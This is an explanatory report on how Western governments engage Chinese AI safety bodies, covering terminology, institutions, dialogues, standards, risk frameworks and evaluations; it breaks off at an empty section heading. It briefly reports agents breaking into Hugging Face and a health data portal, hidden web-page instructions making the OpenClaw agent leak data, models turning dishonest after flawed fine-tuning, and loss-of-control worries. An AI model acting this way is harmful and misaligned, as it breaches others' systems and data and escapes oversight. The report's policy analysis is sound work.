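# Engagement between Western governments and Chinese AI safety organisations and officials

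## Who talks to whom about AI risk, and through which channels?

Western governments and China have discussed the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) at official level since 2023, when a Chinese vice minister attended the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. The Western participants are the United States, Britain, the European Union and its members, Canada and Australia; Singapore sometimes acts as a go-between. The discussions concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time and the agents built on them, which are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. Some of the contact takes place at summits and in closed talks between officials, but much of it is between scientists and retired diplomats at meetings that no government formally runs.

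Governments that compete over AI still have reasons to talk about it. One is misuse. A model that helps a small group build a biological weapon endangers every country the pathogen can reach, and hacking tools cross borders even faster than pathogens. In a May 2026 interview reproduced in Geopolitechs's *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave roughly this reason for talking to Beijing, saying he wanted practices that keep the strongest models away from non-state actors. Another reason is loss of control, when people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham told Parliament in November 2026 that his government's testing institute believes AI could advance faster than the ability to oversee it, though the institute is not certain (Associated Press, 2026). Perhaps the most immediate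 worry is an accident that looks like an attack. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes how nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise in 2026, and how Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing would have had to work out quickly whether Washington was behind the breach.

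### Anquan: one word for safety and security

Some of the difficulty comes from vocabulary. The everyday Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. In engineering English, safety is mostly about the harm a system may do to the people and things around it, and security is about the harm an attacker may do to the system. In *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, Zhao (2026) urges Chinese engineers to keep *anquan* for safety and use another word, *anbao*, for security. His opening example is Britain's AI Safety Institute, which became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. English speakers noticed the change at once, but a translator following normal Chinese usage would translate both names the same way.

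In politics, *anquan* has an even wider range of meanings. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan 2024) explains that it can refer to catastrophic accidents, to a model's cybersecurity, or to "content security", which means keeping a model's answers within political limits. A Chinese official and an American one can therefore both endorse "AI safety" but mean different things by it. A Western reader may mistake a text about censorship for a promise about runaway AI, or dismiss a text about catastrophe as censorship.

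The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard for chatbots and similar services, shows the first danger. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and mainly targets services with "public opinion–shaping attributes or social mobilization capabilities". Developers must sample each source of training data and reject the source if more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". At least 90 percent of a model's sampled outputs must be free of 31 listed risks. Violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, top that list, according to the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and propaganda. Developers must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and refresh it monthly.

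The standard also includes ordinary engineering requirements, such as checks for hidden backdoors and rules on personal data. But its content tests have little to do with what a Western safety researcher usually means by "safety". An earlier technical document, from February 2024, had told developers to watch for deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons. Ng noted in *AI Policy in China* that the first draft of the national standard, from that May, left out those long-term risks. The title has been translated into English in two ways, neither of which would tell a reader what the standard contains. The Chinese drafters used "security", while translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology chose "safety" because they judged that the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems.

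The opposite case dates from July 2024, when the Communist Party's leadership called for oversight systems to ensure AI *anquan*. The phrase appears in a passage on public safety, near mentions of natural disasters, food and drug safety, and biosecurity. Sheehan concludes that the leaders meant large-scale threats to the public there, not chatbot content, which the same document covers elsewhere. A September 2026 column carried by Jewish World Review cites Concordia AI, a Beijing research group, for the view that official concern has shifted from what AI systems can say to what they can do. Foreign negotiators still have to ask each time which meaning of *anquan* is intended.

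### Who can speak for China

Only the party-state, the interlocking organs of the Communist Party and the government, can commit China to anything, and each of its bodies covers only part of AI policy. The foreign ministry conducts diplomacy. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the party's main internet regulator, has led the work on binding rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. The industry ministry is responsible for the companies, and the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, steers economic strategy. The commerce ministry handles trade and China's own export controls.

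Which Chinese officials take part depends on the occasion. The science ministry sent its vice minister to Bletchley in 2023. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side at the first official US–China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, supported by the science and industry ministries, the planning agency and the Cyberspace Administration. Geopolitechs reads that line-up as a sign that Beijing saw the talks largely as a way to steady relations with Washington. In September 2026, Vice Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US trade representative in New York, in talks that produced the plan for an AI warning line, according to the Indonesian newspaper Jawa Pos in *AS dan Tiongkok Siapkan Jalur Peringatan AI untuk Cegah Krisis* (2026).

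Sheehan observed in 2024 that several parts of the Chinese state compete to lead on AI governance. Chinese diplomats may therefore have full authority to negotiate a text but little say over what Chinese developers do. A foreign government that wants a commitment covering the whole system generally needs the backing of the top leadership.

Western governments can also talk to state-linked institutes. Some are part of the state, such as the industry ministry's think tank CAICT, which has tested AI systems since 2018, and the standards committee TC260. Others are laboratories with government backing, such as Shanghai AI Lab. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, an October 2024 survey of public sources, looked for Chinese bodies doing the same work as the American and British safety institutes and recommended several of these as partners. It was more cautious about Peng Cheng Lab because of the lab's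 close links to the Chinese military, although the lab's director has spoken openly about severe AI risks. These institutes can compare test methods with foreigners, draft standards and report back to officials, but their agreement does not bind a ministry. Much the same is true of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese institutions set up in February 2025 as the country's counterpart to foreign safety institutes.

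University centres have more influence than a Western reader might expect. Chinese technology executives say relatively little in public about policy, and professors fill many of the government's advisory bodies. Tsinghua University in Beijing is the most important of these centres' hosts. Xue Lan, who leads one of its institutes, advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and the institute's honorary chair, Fu Ying, is a former vice foreign minister. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts both among the "policy entrepreneurs" behind CnAISDA. Foreigners can easily mistake such people for officials. They can give a well-informed account of the Chinese government's thinking and have a fair chance of getting a message to someone who makes decisions, but they cannot promise what the answer will be.

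Independent organisations are the smallest group and the furthest from power. The best known abroad is Concordia AI, a self-described social enterprise that surveys Chinese policy and research for foreign readers. It has no authority to speak for the state, but its independence is a matter of degree, since in 2024 it worked with CAICT to collect examples of good safety practice from the industry.

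### The Western counterparts

The American body has had three names in three years. It began in late 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. On 3 June 2025 (MeriTalk, *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, which the Commerce Department says better captures the technology's promise. The body is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name in use by 12 October. Because of the same order, Washington calls its talks with China the "SI Dialogue", while Beijing calls them the "AI Dialogue".

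The centre's name has changed more than its work. The mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* differs from the one in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* mainly in replacing "AI" with "SI". Both versions include testing "adversary" systems for backdoors and resisting what Washington considers burdensome regulation abroad. The centre has assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. This work does not make it a natural partner for a Chinese institute, and it does not run the diplomacy. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side in 2024, and Bessent's Treasury had a leading role in 2026. In October 2026 the White House was planning to bring three of the centre's senior officials under its own direction, according to a report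 relayed in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

Britain announced its AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, during the Bletchley summit, and renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* put weapons, cyberattacks and crime at the centre of the institute's work and ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, said the work would not change. The Associated Press puts CAISSI's budget at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's.

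The EU's counterpart is the European AI Office, part of the European Commission, which created it on 24 January 2024. According to the Commission, the office has more than 125 staff and an AI safety unit. Unlike the other two, it is a regulator. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to act through the office to investigate makers of general-purpose models and enforce the EU's AI Act against them, as the law firm WSGR explains in *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The office therefore deals with Chinese developers that offer such models in Europe first as a supervisor.

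All three belong to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which does not include China. Safety institutes and government offices from nine countries and the European Commission launched it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from this name too, renaming the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* lists the members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

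### Track 1, Track 1.5 and Track 2

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. In Track 1, officials meet officials and speak under instructions. No other track can produce a government commitment or a working hotline. Speaking under instructions is also a weakness, because each side tends to arrive with positions already cleared at home. The 2024 Geneva talks ended without a joint statement or project. In separate readouts, or official accounts of the meeting, the United States raised China's misuse of AI and China objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports, citing people who attended, that the Chinese delegation treated worries about runaway AI as academic. Track 1 also depends on who is in office. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the same newspaper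 that he had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue and found little interest.

Track 1.5 dialogues include both officials and outsiders such as professors, company researchers and former ministers. The officials usually attend in a personal capacity, so a ministry can try out an idea, or hear one, without endorsing it. Nothing said there is binding, and governments can reject the outcome.

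Track 2 dialogues exclude serving officials. The Brookings Institution and a Tsinghua centre run one on AI and security. Another series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, brings together senior scientists from China and the West and has issued joint statements on risks and red lines. Participants can argue about definitions and speculate about dangers that a diplomat would need permission to mention. Xiao, in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, values these exchanges for reducing misunderstanding. This modest claim is believable, though Xiao is a scholar at Tsinghua, which has a stake in such meetings. Whether the discussions influence policy depends on which officials the participants can reach afterwards. Chinese participants may have access to quite senior officials, so a meeting that is formally Track 2 can work rather like Track 1.5.

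### Timeline, 2023 to December 2026

- **November 2023:** China, the United States, the EU and others sign the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI risks.
- **November 2023:** Presidents Biden and Xi meet at Woodside, California, and authorise official talks on AI.
- **14 May 2024:** American and Chinese officials hold their first government-to-government AI dialogue, in Geneva.
- **November 2024:** Biden and Xi agree in Lima that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.
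- **February 2025:** Chinese institutions launch CnAISDA.
- **26 July 2025:** China announces its Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai.
- **May 2026:** Presidents Trump and Xi agree, during Trump's visit to China, to open a new official AI dialogue.
- **September 2026:** Washington and Beijing agree to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents.
- **November 2026:** Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen.
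- **30 November 2026:** Burnham says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester compact" on controlling AI.

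## How do Chinese AI safety organisations influence governance at home?

Chinese AI safety organisations influence policy mainly by supplying technical details that officials can adopt, such as definitions of risk, test methods and draft standards. They cannot order a company to change a product. Ministries and the Communist Party's leaders choose which of the organisations' ideas become rules. So far the authorities have accepted more testing and monitoring, while leaving developers fairly free to build and release models.

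Concordia AI, one of these organisations, is also a main English-language source on the others. It released *State of AI Safety in China (2026)* on 14 July 2026, and it writes a newsletter on Chinese policy, AI Safety in China. The newsletter is detailed and points out gaps in official work. But Concordia sits on a standards group that it covers, has written risk frameworks with a laboratory and a company in the same field, and has a reason to present that field as serious and worth foreign attention. The dates and texts it reports are easy to check, but its judgements of how much a document matters deserve more caution.

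### The main organisations

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the industry ministry's think tank, is the closest of these bodies to the state. It tests models, drafts standards and runs the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), through which it collects safety promises from companies.

Shanghai AI Laboratory has government backing too, but it is a research institute that trains its own models and tests other developers'. Its director, Zhou Bowen, chairs the national standards group on AI safety. The laboratory's researchers also explain policy in public. When China updated its national safety framework in 2025, one of them, Wang Yingchun, wrote a commentary for the website of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator.

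Two institutes in the capital are easily confused. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is a non-profit research institute that the science ministry and the city government helped found in 2018. It mostly builds models and brings scientists together, and safety is only part of its work. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) is newer and works only on safety and governance. Its head, Zeng Yi, is an AI researcher who has served on the UN secretary-general's advisory body on AI. His best route to Chinese officials is probably the World Internet Conference, an annual event that the Cyberspace Administration organises.

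Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, which Xue Lan heads, does policy research and depends largely on its members' advisory posts for influence.

Concordia has no such posts and instead gains influence by publishing test results and working with better-connected partners. For example, it wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) with the developer Z.AI. Several of the state-linked bodies also belong to CnAISDA, the network that represents them to foreign safety institutes.

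Only a small group of people is involved. Wei Kai of CAICT is a vice-chair of the group that Zhou chairs, and he contributed to a World Internet Conference study that Zeng led. A foreign reader who finds similar warnings in a draft standard, a think-tank report and a conference paper may therefore be reading the views of the same people rather than three independent assessments.

### Technical standards

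The standards committee TC260 gives experts their most regular route into policy. It drafts the national standards on cybersecurity and AI safety, including the chatbot standard that took effect in November 2025. That standard is formally "recommended", but regulators use tests of this kind when they review a chatbot service before launch, so developers can't easily ignore them.

TC260 also issues a broader document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists risks and suggests responses to them. The first version dates from September 2024 and the second from 15 September 2025. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025) reports that the government drafted the second version with research organisations and leading companies. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) finds growing concern in that version about the abuse of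 open-source models and loss of control. In his commentary for the regulator, Wang described the core aim as keeping the technology under human control, and listed "the long-term survival of humanity" alongside national security and social stability (China Daily, 2025). A third version was out by 23 September 2026.

The framework is non-binding guidance. It serves as a plan for later standards, which matter more. In January 2025 TC260 published a blueprint of the standards it intended to write to implement the first framework. By spring 2026 it had not yet updated the blueprint to match the second framework, so there was no list of planned standards for implementing the new language on loss of control.

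That job now falls to a new group. On 20 March 2026 TC260 set up an AI Safety Working Group, known as WG9, with Zhou in the chair. The vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency team CNCERT, a research institute of the public security ministry and a state centre that evaluates IT security. At the first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for ways in which countries could recognise each other's test results, according to AI Safety in China. The priorities for 2026 that TC260 published four days later are more ordinary:

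- classifying and grading the security of AI applications
- assessing how mature an organisation's AI security is
- services that imitate human companions
- the safety of agents
- guardrails, meaning software that blocks harmful inputs or outputs
- data security and personal information.

Agent safety had become a higher priority because OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts on a user's computer, spread quickly in China early in 2026. On 5 February the industry ministry's vulnerability database carried a warning about serious security risks in some versions. In March CNCERT described how hidden instructions on a web page could make the agent leak data. The Ministry of State Security then published a guide titled "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which drew more than a million views on one social network. TC260 followed with a draft guide to installing, running and removing the program safely,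 and AIIA tested cloud platforms that offered it.

Within weeks TC260 had also produced a 90-page study of agents in general. The study, which Concordia summarised in AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), lists 11 threats and proposes eight new standards, six for the next one or two years. Most of the threats are near-term, such as data leaks and unauthorised tool use. A few of the remedies, such as limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, would also help against loss of control. This is perhaps the clearest way safety experts influence governance in China. They had been working on agent safety before the scare, so they had drafts to offer when officials suddenly wanted answers.

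Concordia joined WG9 that spring. Membership lets it help draft national standards, which is unusual for an independent body, but state institutions hold the chair and all the vice-chair positions.

### Company commitments

AIIA organises companies' voluntary AI safety commitments. In December 2024 it persuaded 17 Chinese companies to sign a set covering matters such as safety teams, adversarial testing and openness about how models work. In early February 2026, just as the OpenClaw warnings began, 13 companies signed a second set on agents.

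The first set resembles what Western developers had promised at the Seoul summit of May 2024. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called this a surprising consensus between developers in the two countries. The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Party's political goals seriously constrain individual companies and scientists, so similar wording does not show that Chinese companies are as free to act on it. Both points can be true, because a Chinese company may sincerely test for dangerous capabilities and still have to follow the Party's priorities when the two conflict.

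Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, observe that outsiders cannot easily tell from a company's own statements whether it has fully put in place the safeguards it promised. They recommend reviewing the records of each commitment, testing the model's behaviour and, eventually, technical verification of the hardware. The same difficulty applies to Western commitments. CAICT, which organises the Chinese commitments, is a think tank under the ministry responsible for the industry. This position gives it some leverage over the companies but also a stake in the industry's success.

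### A risk framework with red and yellow lines

Standards and promises mostly don't specify how dangerous a model must be before its developer should hold it back. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia tried to define that threshold in their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, first published in July 2025 and updated to version 2.0 on 19 July 2026. No company has to follow the framework, which is separate from TC260's national framework, though that has also had a version 2.0.

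The framework sets red lines, which mark outcomes that the developer must treat as unacceptable, and yellow lines, which give early warning that a model is approaching a red line. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), a paper from the laboratory, had argued that models below the yellow line need only basic tests, while models above it need stricter checks. The "45°" refers to a line on a chart along which safety and capability rise at the same rate.

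To decide where a model stands, assessors consider its capability together with the setting in which people will use it and the actors who might cause harm with it. Suppose a model can find and exploit flaws in ordinary business software. If the developer runs it on its own servers, checks users' identities and watches for abuse, the risk may be tolerable. If anyone can download the model, the same skill is more dangerous. The assessment puts the model in one of three zones:

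- **Green:** the developer can release the model with standard precautions.
- **Yellow:** the developer needs stronger safeguards and should restrict release.
- **Red:** the developer should suspend release, and possibly development, until a new assessment.

The 2.0 version sets red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, large-scale manipulation and loss of control.

The laboratory has applied the method to real models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covered seven areas and found that no model had crossed a red line. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and the researchers could not rule out the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. A 2026 update with the same title, by Liu, Yu and colleagues, covered 13 models, eight Chinese and five American, in five areas.

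Some of the new results were worrying. Models became dishonest on unrelated subjects too when only 1 to 5 percent of the data used for further training was flawed. Agents that build up their own memory and tools gradually began to behave less safely, and reminders in their instructions gave only superficial protection. The models still failed at hacking tasks that needed long planning. These tests date from January 2026 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about the strongest models now in use.

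Most of the framework's yellow-zone precautions assume that the developer controls access to the model. But leading developers in China often release open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Once the weights are public, the developer can't check identities, filter requests or withdraw the model. In the companion framework of November 2026, Tse and colleagues respond by advising developers to set a lower danger threshold for open-weight models, and to test what a skilled attacker could get out of them after removing their safeguards. They also add a fourth consideration, how well society could withstand the harm.

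They cite Z.AI's own GLM-5.3 as an example. The company first let vetted security partners examine the model under controlled conditions, then opened wider access through its servers, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The staged release is evidence that a Chinese developer will delay publication because of possible misuse, but not that one would refuse to publish at all.

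The companion framework is weaker than its talk of red lines suggests, for two reasons. Tse and colleagues ask for a "holistic judgment" rather than a separate test on each count, which leaves the decision largely with the developer. They also leave out loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes it worse. They may be right, but some of them work for a company that regularly releases its models' weights.

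### Published evaluations

Concordia measures risk across the industry with its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which runs existing benchmarks on leading models in four areas: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Some benchmarks measure what a model can do, and others measure how reliably it refuses harmful requests or behaves safely. Concordia combines the two into a "risk index", so a capable model with poor safeguards scores worst.

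The first edition, in late 2025, covered models from 15 developers. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the highest recorded index had risen within a year by 50 percent for loss of control, 38 percent for biology, 31 percent for cyberattacks and 17 percent for chemistry. A follow-up in May 2026 reported that safeguards against misuse were improving, while safety against loss of control had stalled. Version 2.0, which Concordia launched in Shanghai on 19 July 2026, reported that the indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of the increase may come from changes to the platform rather than the models, so it is safer not to treat the old and new figures as a single series.

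Benchmarks are a rough guide to danger. A model that answers exam questions about toxins may still be of little help in a laboratory, and an index does not measure how likely a real attack is. The platform is useful because it lets Concordia repeat the same measurements and compare developers by name. In the first edition, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had stable, low risk scores in all four areas, whereas the Chinese DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax families had early spikes in risk. Concordia, which is based in Beijing, was able to publish that comparison, and *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, still covered the platform.

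CAICT, by contrast, usually publishes its results without saying which model got which score. In November 2025 it released tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI, rating two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of the outputs could do damage without changes, AI Safety in China reported. Officials and companies can learn from these figures that the problem is general, but customers can't use them to avoid the worst model.

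CAICT's link to the ministry gives it a way to influence companies that Concordia lacks. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that companies register for CAICT's assessments and receive certificates, so CAICT can shape what they prepare for. On 10 February 2026 it added "frontier safety" to its benchmark, including deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. But the first results of 2026 dealt with agents on personal devices, and the tests announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new category.

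### A briefing to the Politburo

The most direct way to influence policy is to speak to the leaders themselves. On 25 April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's two dozen or so top officials, held a study session on AI. Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the lecture. Xi Jinping told the session that AI brings unprecedented risks and called for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

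Officials have continued to take up those words. In September 2025 TC260 issued guidelines on responding to AI emergencies, as AI Safety in China reported. In July 2026 the chair's statement of the World AI Conference, which Xi attended for the first time, called for nearly the same set of systems. When the top leader uses a phrase, every lower body has a reason to produce work on that topic, which is why experts care so much about getting him to use one.

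It is much harder to say how far Zheng was responsible. The Party does not publish these lectures, and Xi's remarks at a study session are not simply a response to the speaker. The leadership had already called for oversight of AI safety in July 2024, nine months before the lecture. Zheng is also an eminent engineer rather than the head of a safety organisation, so the episode shows that leaders listen to scientists on AI risk, but not that they listened to any of the organisations described here.

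### The World Internet Conference study

Zeng Yi has twice used the World Internet Conference to bring frontier risks before the regulator that organises it, each time through a study he led with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The first, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), proposed a global system centred on the United Nations, with emergency measures that included suspending dangerous experiments and halting the use of a model. Concordia thought the study could affect the regulator's views, but noted that the official accounts of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI.

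The second, more practical study, from November 2026, examines how ready 24 countries are to deal with frontier AI risks, using public information up to 31 August 2026. It gives each country one of five grades on each of 22 indicators, which are grouped under six dimensions. The top two grades, S and A, count as "relatively stable arrangements". On laws, for example, a country can earn an A if it has dedicated AI rules and its authorities have investigated or penalised a specific AI product.

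| Dimension | Share of assessments with stable arrangements | Weakest indicator, with number of countries out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Resources and capacity to carry out policy: 7 |
| Monitoring, early warning and response | 44% | Registers of AI systems and audits of their activity: 6 |
| Coordination and capacity building | 41% | Cross-border alerts and joint exercises: 7 |
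| Verification and compliance | 36% | Incident reporting and sharing of near misses: 6 |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Risk mitigation and control of deployment: 5 |
| Accountability | 27% | Data, supply chains and open-source models: 5 |

Fewer than 30 percent of the countries have stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents. Governments have been much better at setting up offices and writing standards than at finding out when something has gone wrong. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggest common fields for incident reports, specialist contact points in each country and joint exercises. A US–China incident channel would probably need all three.

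The researchers relied on public evidence and recorded a "no" where they found none, although they accept that an arrangement might still exist. A competent agency that publishes little would therefore score badly, while a well-documented but untested one might score better than it should. They give no overall score or ranking of countries. They do report, fairly candidly for a conference run by a Chinese regulator, that upper-middle-income countries, the group that includes China, are substantially less ready than rich ones.

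The study excludes military AI and carries a disclaimer that its conclusions represent no institution or country. Contributors include state telecom companies, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei, CAICT and foreign experts. Their involvement makes the findings harder for Chinese officials to dismiss, but it also makes sharp criticism of any one participant unlikely.

### Binding rules, voluntary promises and the limits of independence

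Few of the documents in which safety organisations have the greatest say have legal force.

| Document | Issued by | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on AI companions, April 2026 | Cyberspace Administration and four other agencies | Binding since 15 July 2026 |
| AI ethics review measures, April 2026 | Industry ministry and nine other bodies | Binding |
| National standard for chatbots, 2025 | Standardization Administration, from a TC260 draft | Formally recommended, but used in official reviews |
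| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, 2025 | TC260 | Guidance |
| Agent safety commitments, February 2026 | AIIA and 13 companies | Voluntary |
| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0, July 2026 | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia | Voluntary |

The binding ethics measures give experts a chance to influence how AI projects are reviewed. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up committees to review AI projects before they begin. An earlier draft had asked for this only where conditions allowed, but the ministries removed that exception. CAICT and another state institute are now writing the standards that will determine what a review involves. CAICT has also said it may set up a centre to carry out reviews for other organisations, so it could both help write the standards and apply them.

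By contrast, officials weakened the rules on AI companions, at least for adults. The December 2025 draft covered all human-like AI and required a person to take over a conversation in an emergency such as a suicide threat. The final text covers only services that offer continuous emotional interaction, and it calls for "necessary intervention measures" and contacting a guardian or emergency contact. Officials also changed a chapter title to put "promotion" before regulation. Protections for minors became stricter and include a ban on virtual partners. The regulator was more willing to burden companies when the harm was familiar and the public cared about it than when the duty was expensive to carry out at scale.

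Officials have paid less attention to loss of control. In its November 2025 report, CAICT rated it a "medium-low" priority because the harm would be very severe but seemed unlikely in the near term, though it still advised long-term monitoring. By September 2026 the Cyberspace Administration itself was drawing attention to loss of control and AI-assisted biological threats, so official concern has grown since the CAICT report. But economic policy works against this concern. The Carnegie Endowment notes that China has relied increasingly on AI for economic growth since DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025.

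Chinese scholars can openly propose strict AI safety legislation, but China has not yet adopted a general AI law. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences has argued that the State Council should have legal power to suspend the development of an AI system that threatens human survival. No statute yet gives the government a power designed for that purpose. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 mentioned AI safety but added no binding duties for AI developers. By April 2026 three groups of legal scholars had published drafts or proposals for a comprehensive law, but that month state media published two articles arguing that conditions were "not ripe" and that such a law would be too rigid.

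An independent organisation works under narrower limits than a professor at a state academy. Concordia cannot investigate accidents, fine anyone or require a company to hand over an unreleased model. It has some freedom to criticise state bodies. Its newsletter called it surprising that CAICT's 2025 report left out biological and nuclear misuse, and pointed out that CAICT's published tests had become narrower that year. In these issues, the newsletter criticises what state testers have missed and when they publish. It does not question the Party's right to include political censorship in the meaning of safety, which is the China Media Project's central complaint. A foreign reader cannot tell whether Concordia agrees with the Party on this or considers the subject too risky to raise.

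## Does China have a counterpart to Western AI safety institutes?

China has an organisation that can talk to foreign AI safety institutes, but not one that does the same work. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) links most of the country's leading AI research institutions and has government backing. It does not test models itself, and researchers found in 2025 that it had no staff or budget of its own. A Western institute that wants to compare test results with China can contact CnAISDA, but would still have to find out which laboratory would run the tests and which officials would have to agree.

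### What a Western institute needs from a partner

Some cooperation between institutes is easy, since anyone can read and copy a published test method. Running a joint test, or privately warning a partner about a dangerous capability, is harder because the partner needs a mandate from its government, staff who can do the testing, a secure way to handle the results, and the authority to make and keep promises.

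Britain set up its institute with about £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let the American centre evaluate their models before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

Test results need secure handling because they can help attackers. According to the summary in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's institute argues that evaluators should explain their aims and methods openly but withhold some details, such as test data on biological weapons or successful ways around a model's safeguards. If Western institutes follow that advice, they can share a good deal with China without special arrangements, but they could share the most useful warnings only with a partner they trust.

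### How CnAISDA came about

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces CnAISDA to a small group of well-connected experts. The group includes Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Zeng Yi and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Yao has been unusually blunt about the danger of AI, telling a Shanghai audience in 2024 that advanced AI amounts to a new species and that people will be "eliminated" if they do nothing.

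Britain and the United States created their institutes in late 2023, which led some Chinese experts to want a counterpart so they could take part in the same discussions. In June 2024, several Chinese speakers at a conference in Beijing publicly supported the idea. A month later, the Communist Party called for AI safety oversight, which some observers took as a sign that an institute was coming.

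Several groups then competed for the role. New institutions opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and people set up websites claiming to represent a Chinese institute. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024, and in September he showed a slide at the United Nations that named a different network as China's rough equivalent of a safety institute. No official announcement followed for months.

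CnAISDA finally had its launch event on 11 February 2025, alongside the AI summit in Paris. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists eight founding members:

- Tsinghua University
- Peking University
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI)
- Shanghai AI Laboratory
- Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
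- CAICT
- the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), which belongs to the industry ministry, as CAICT does.

Zeng's own Beijing-AISI is not on the list, although he is one of CnAISDA's experts. Unlike the others on the list, CCID had done little international work on AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support, or represent industry's interests among members who care more about safety.

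By choosing a network, the government avoided picking one institution over its rivals. Canada, France and India had also divided the job among existing organisations. Geopolitechs, whose author attended side events in Paris, offered a less flattering explanation: Chinese institutions had no agreed leader on AI safety, and the government had not made up its mind. The two explanations are compatible, since an undecided government has good reason to avoid picking one institution.

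The name was also chosen partly for diplomatic reasons. "Safety" comes before "development" in the English name but after it in the Chinese one. The Chinese name also calls the body a "network", and its founders may have preferred "association" in English to avoid confusion with the International Network.

### Mandate, staff, secrecy and authority

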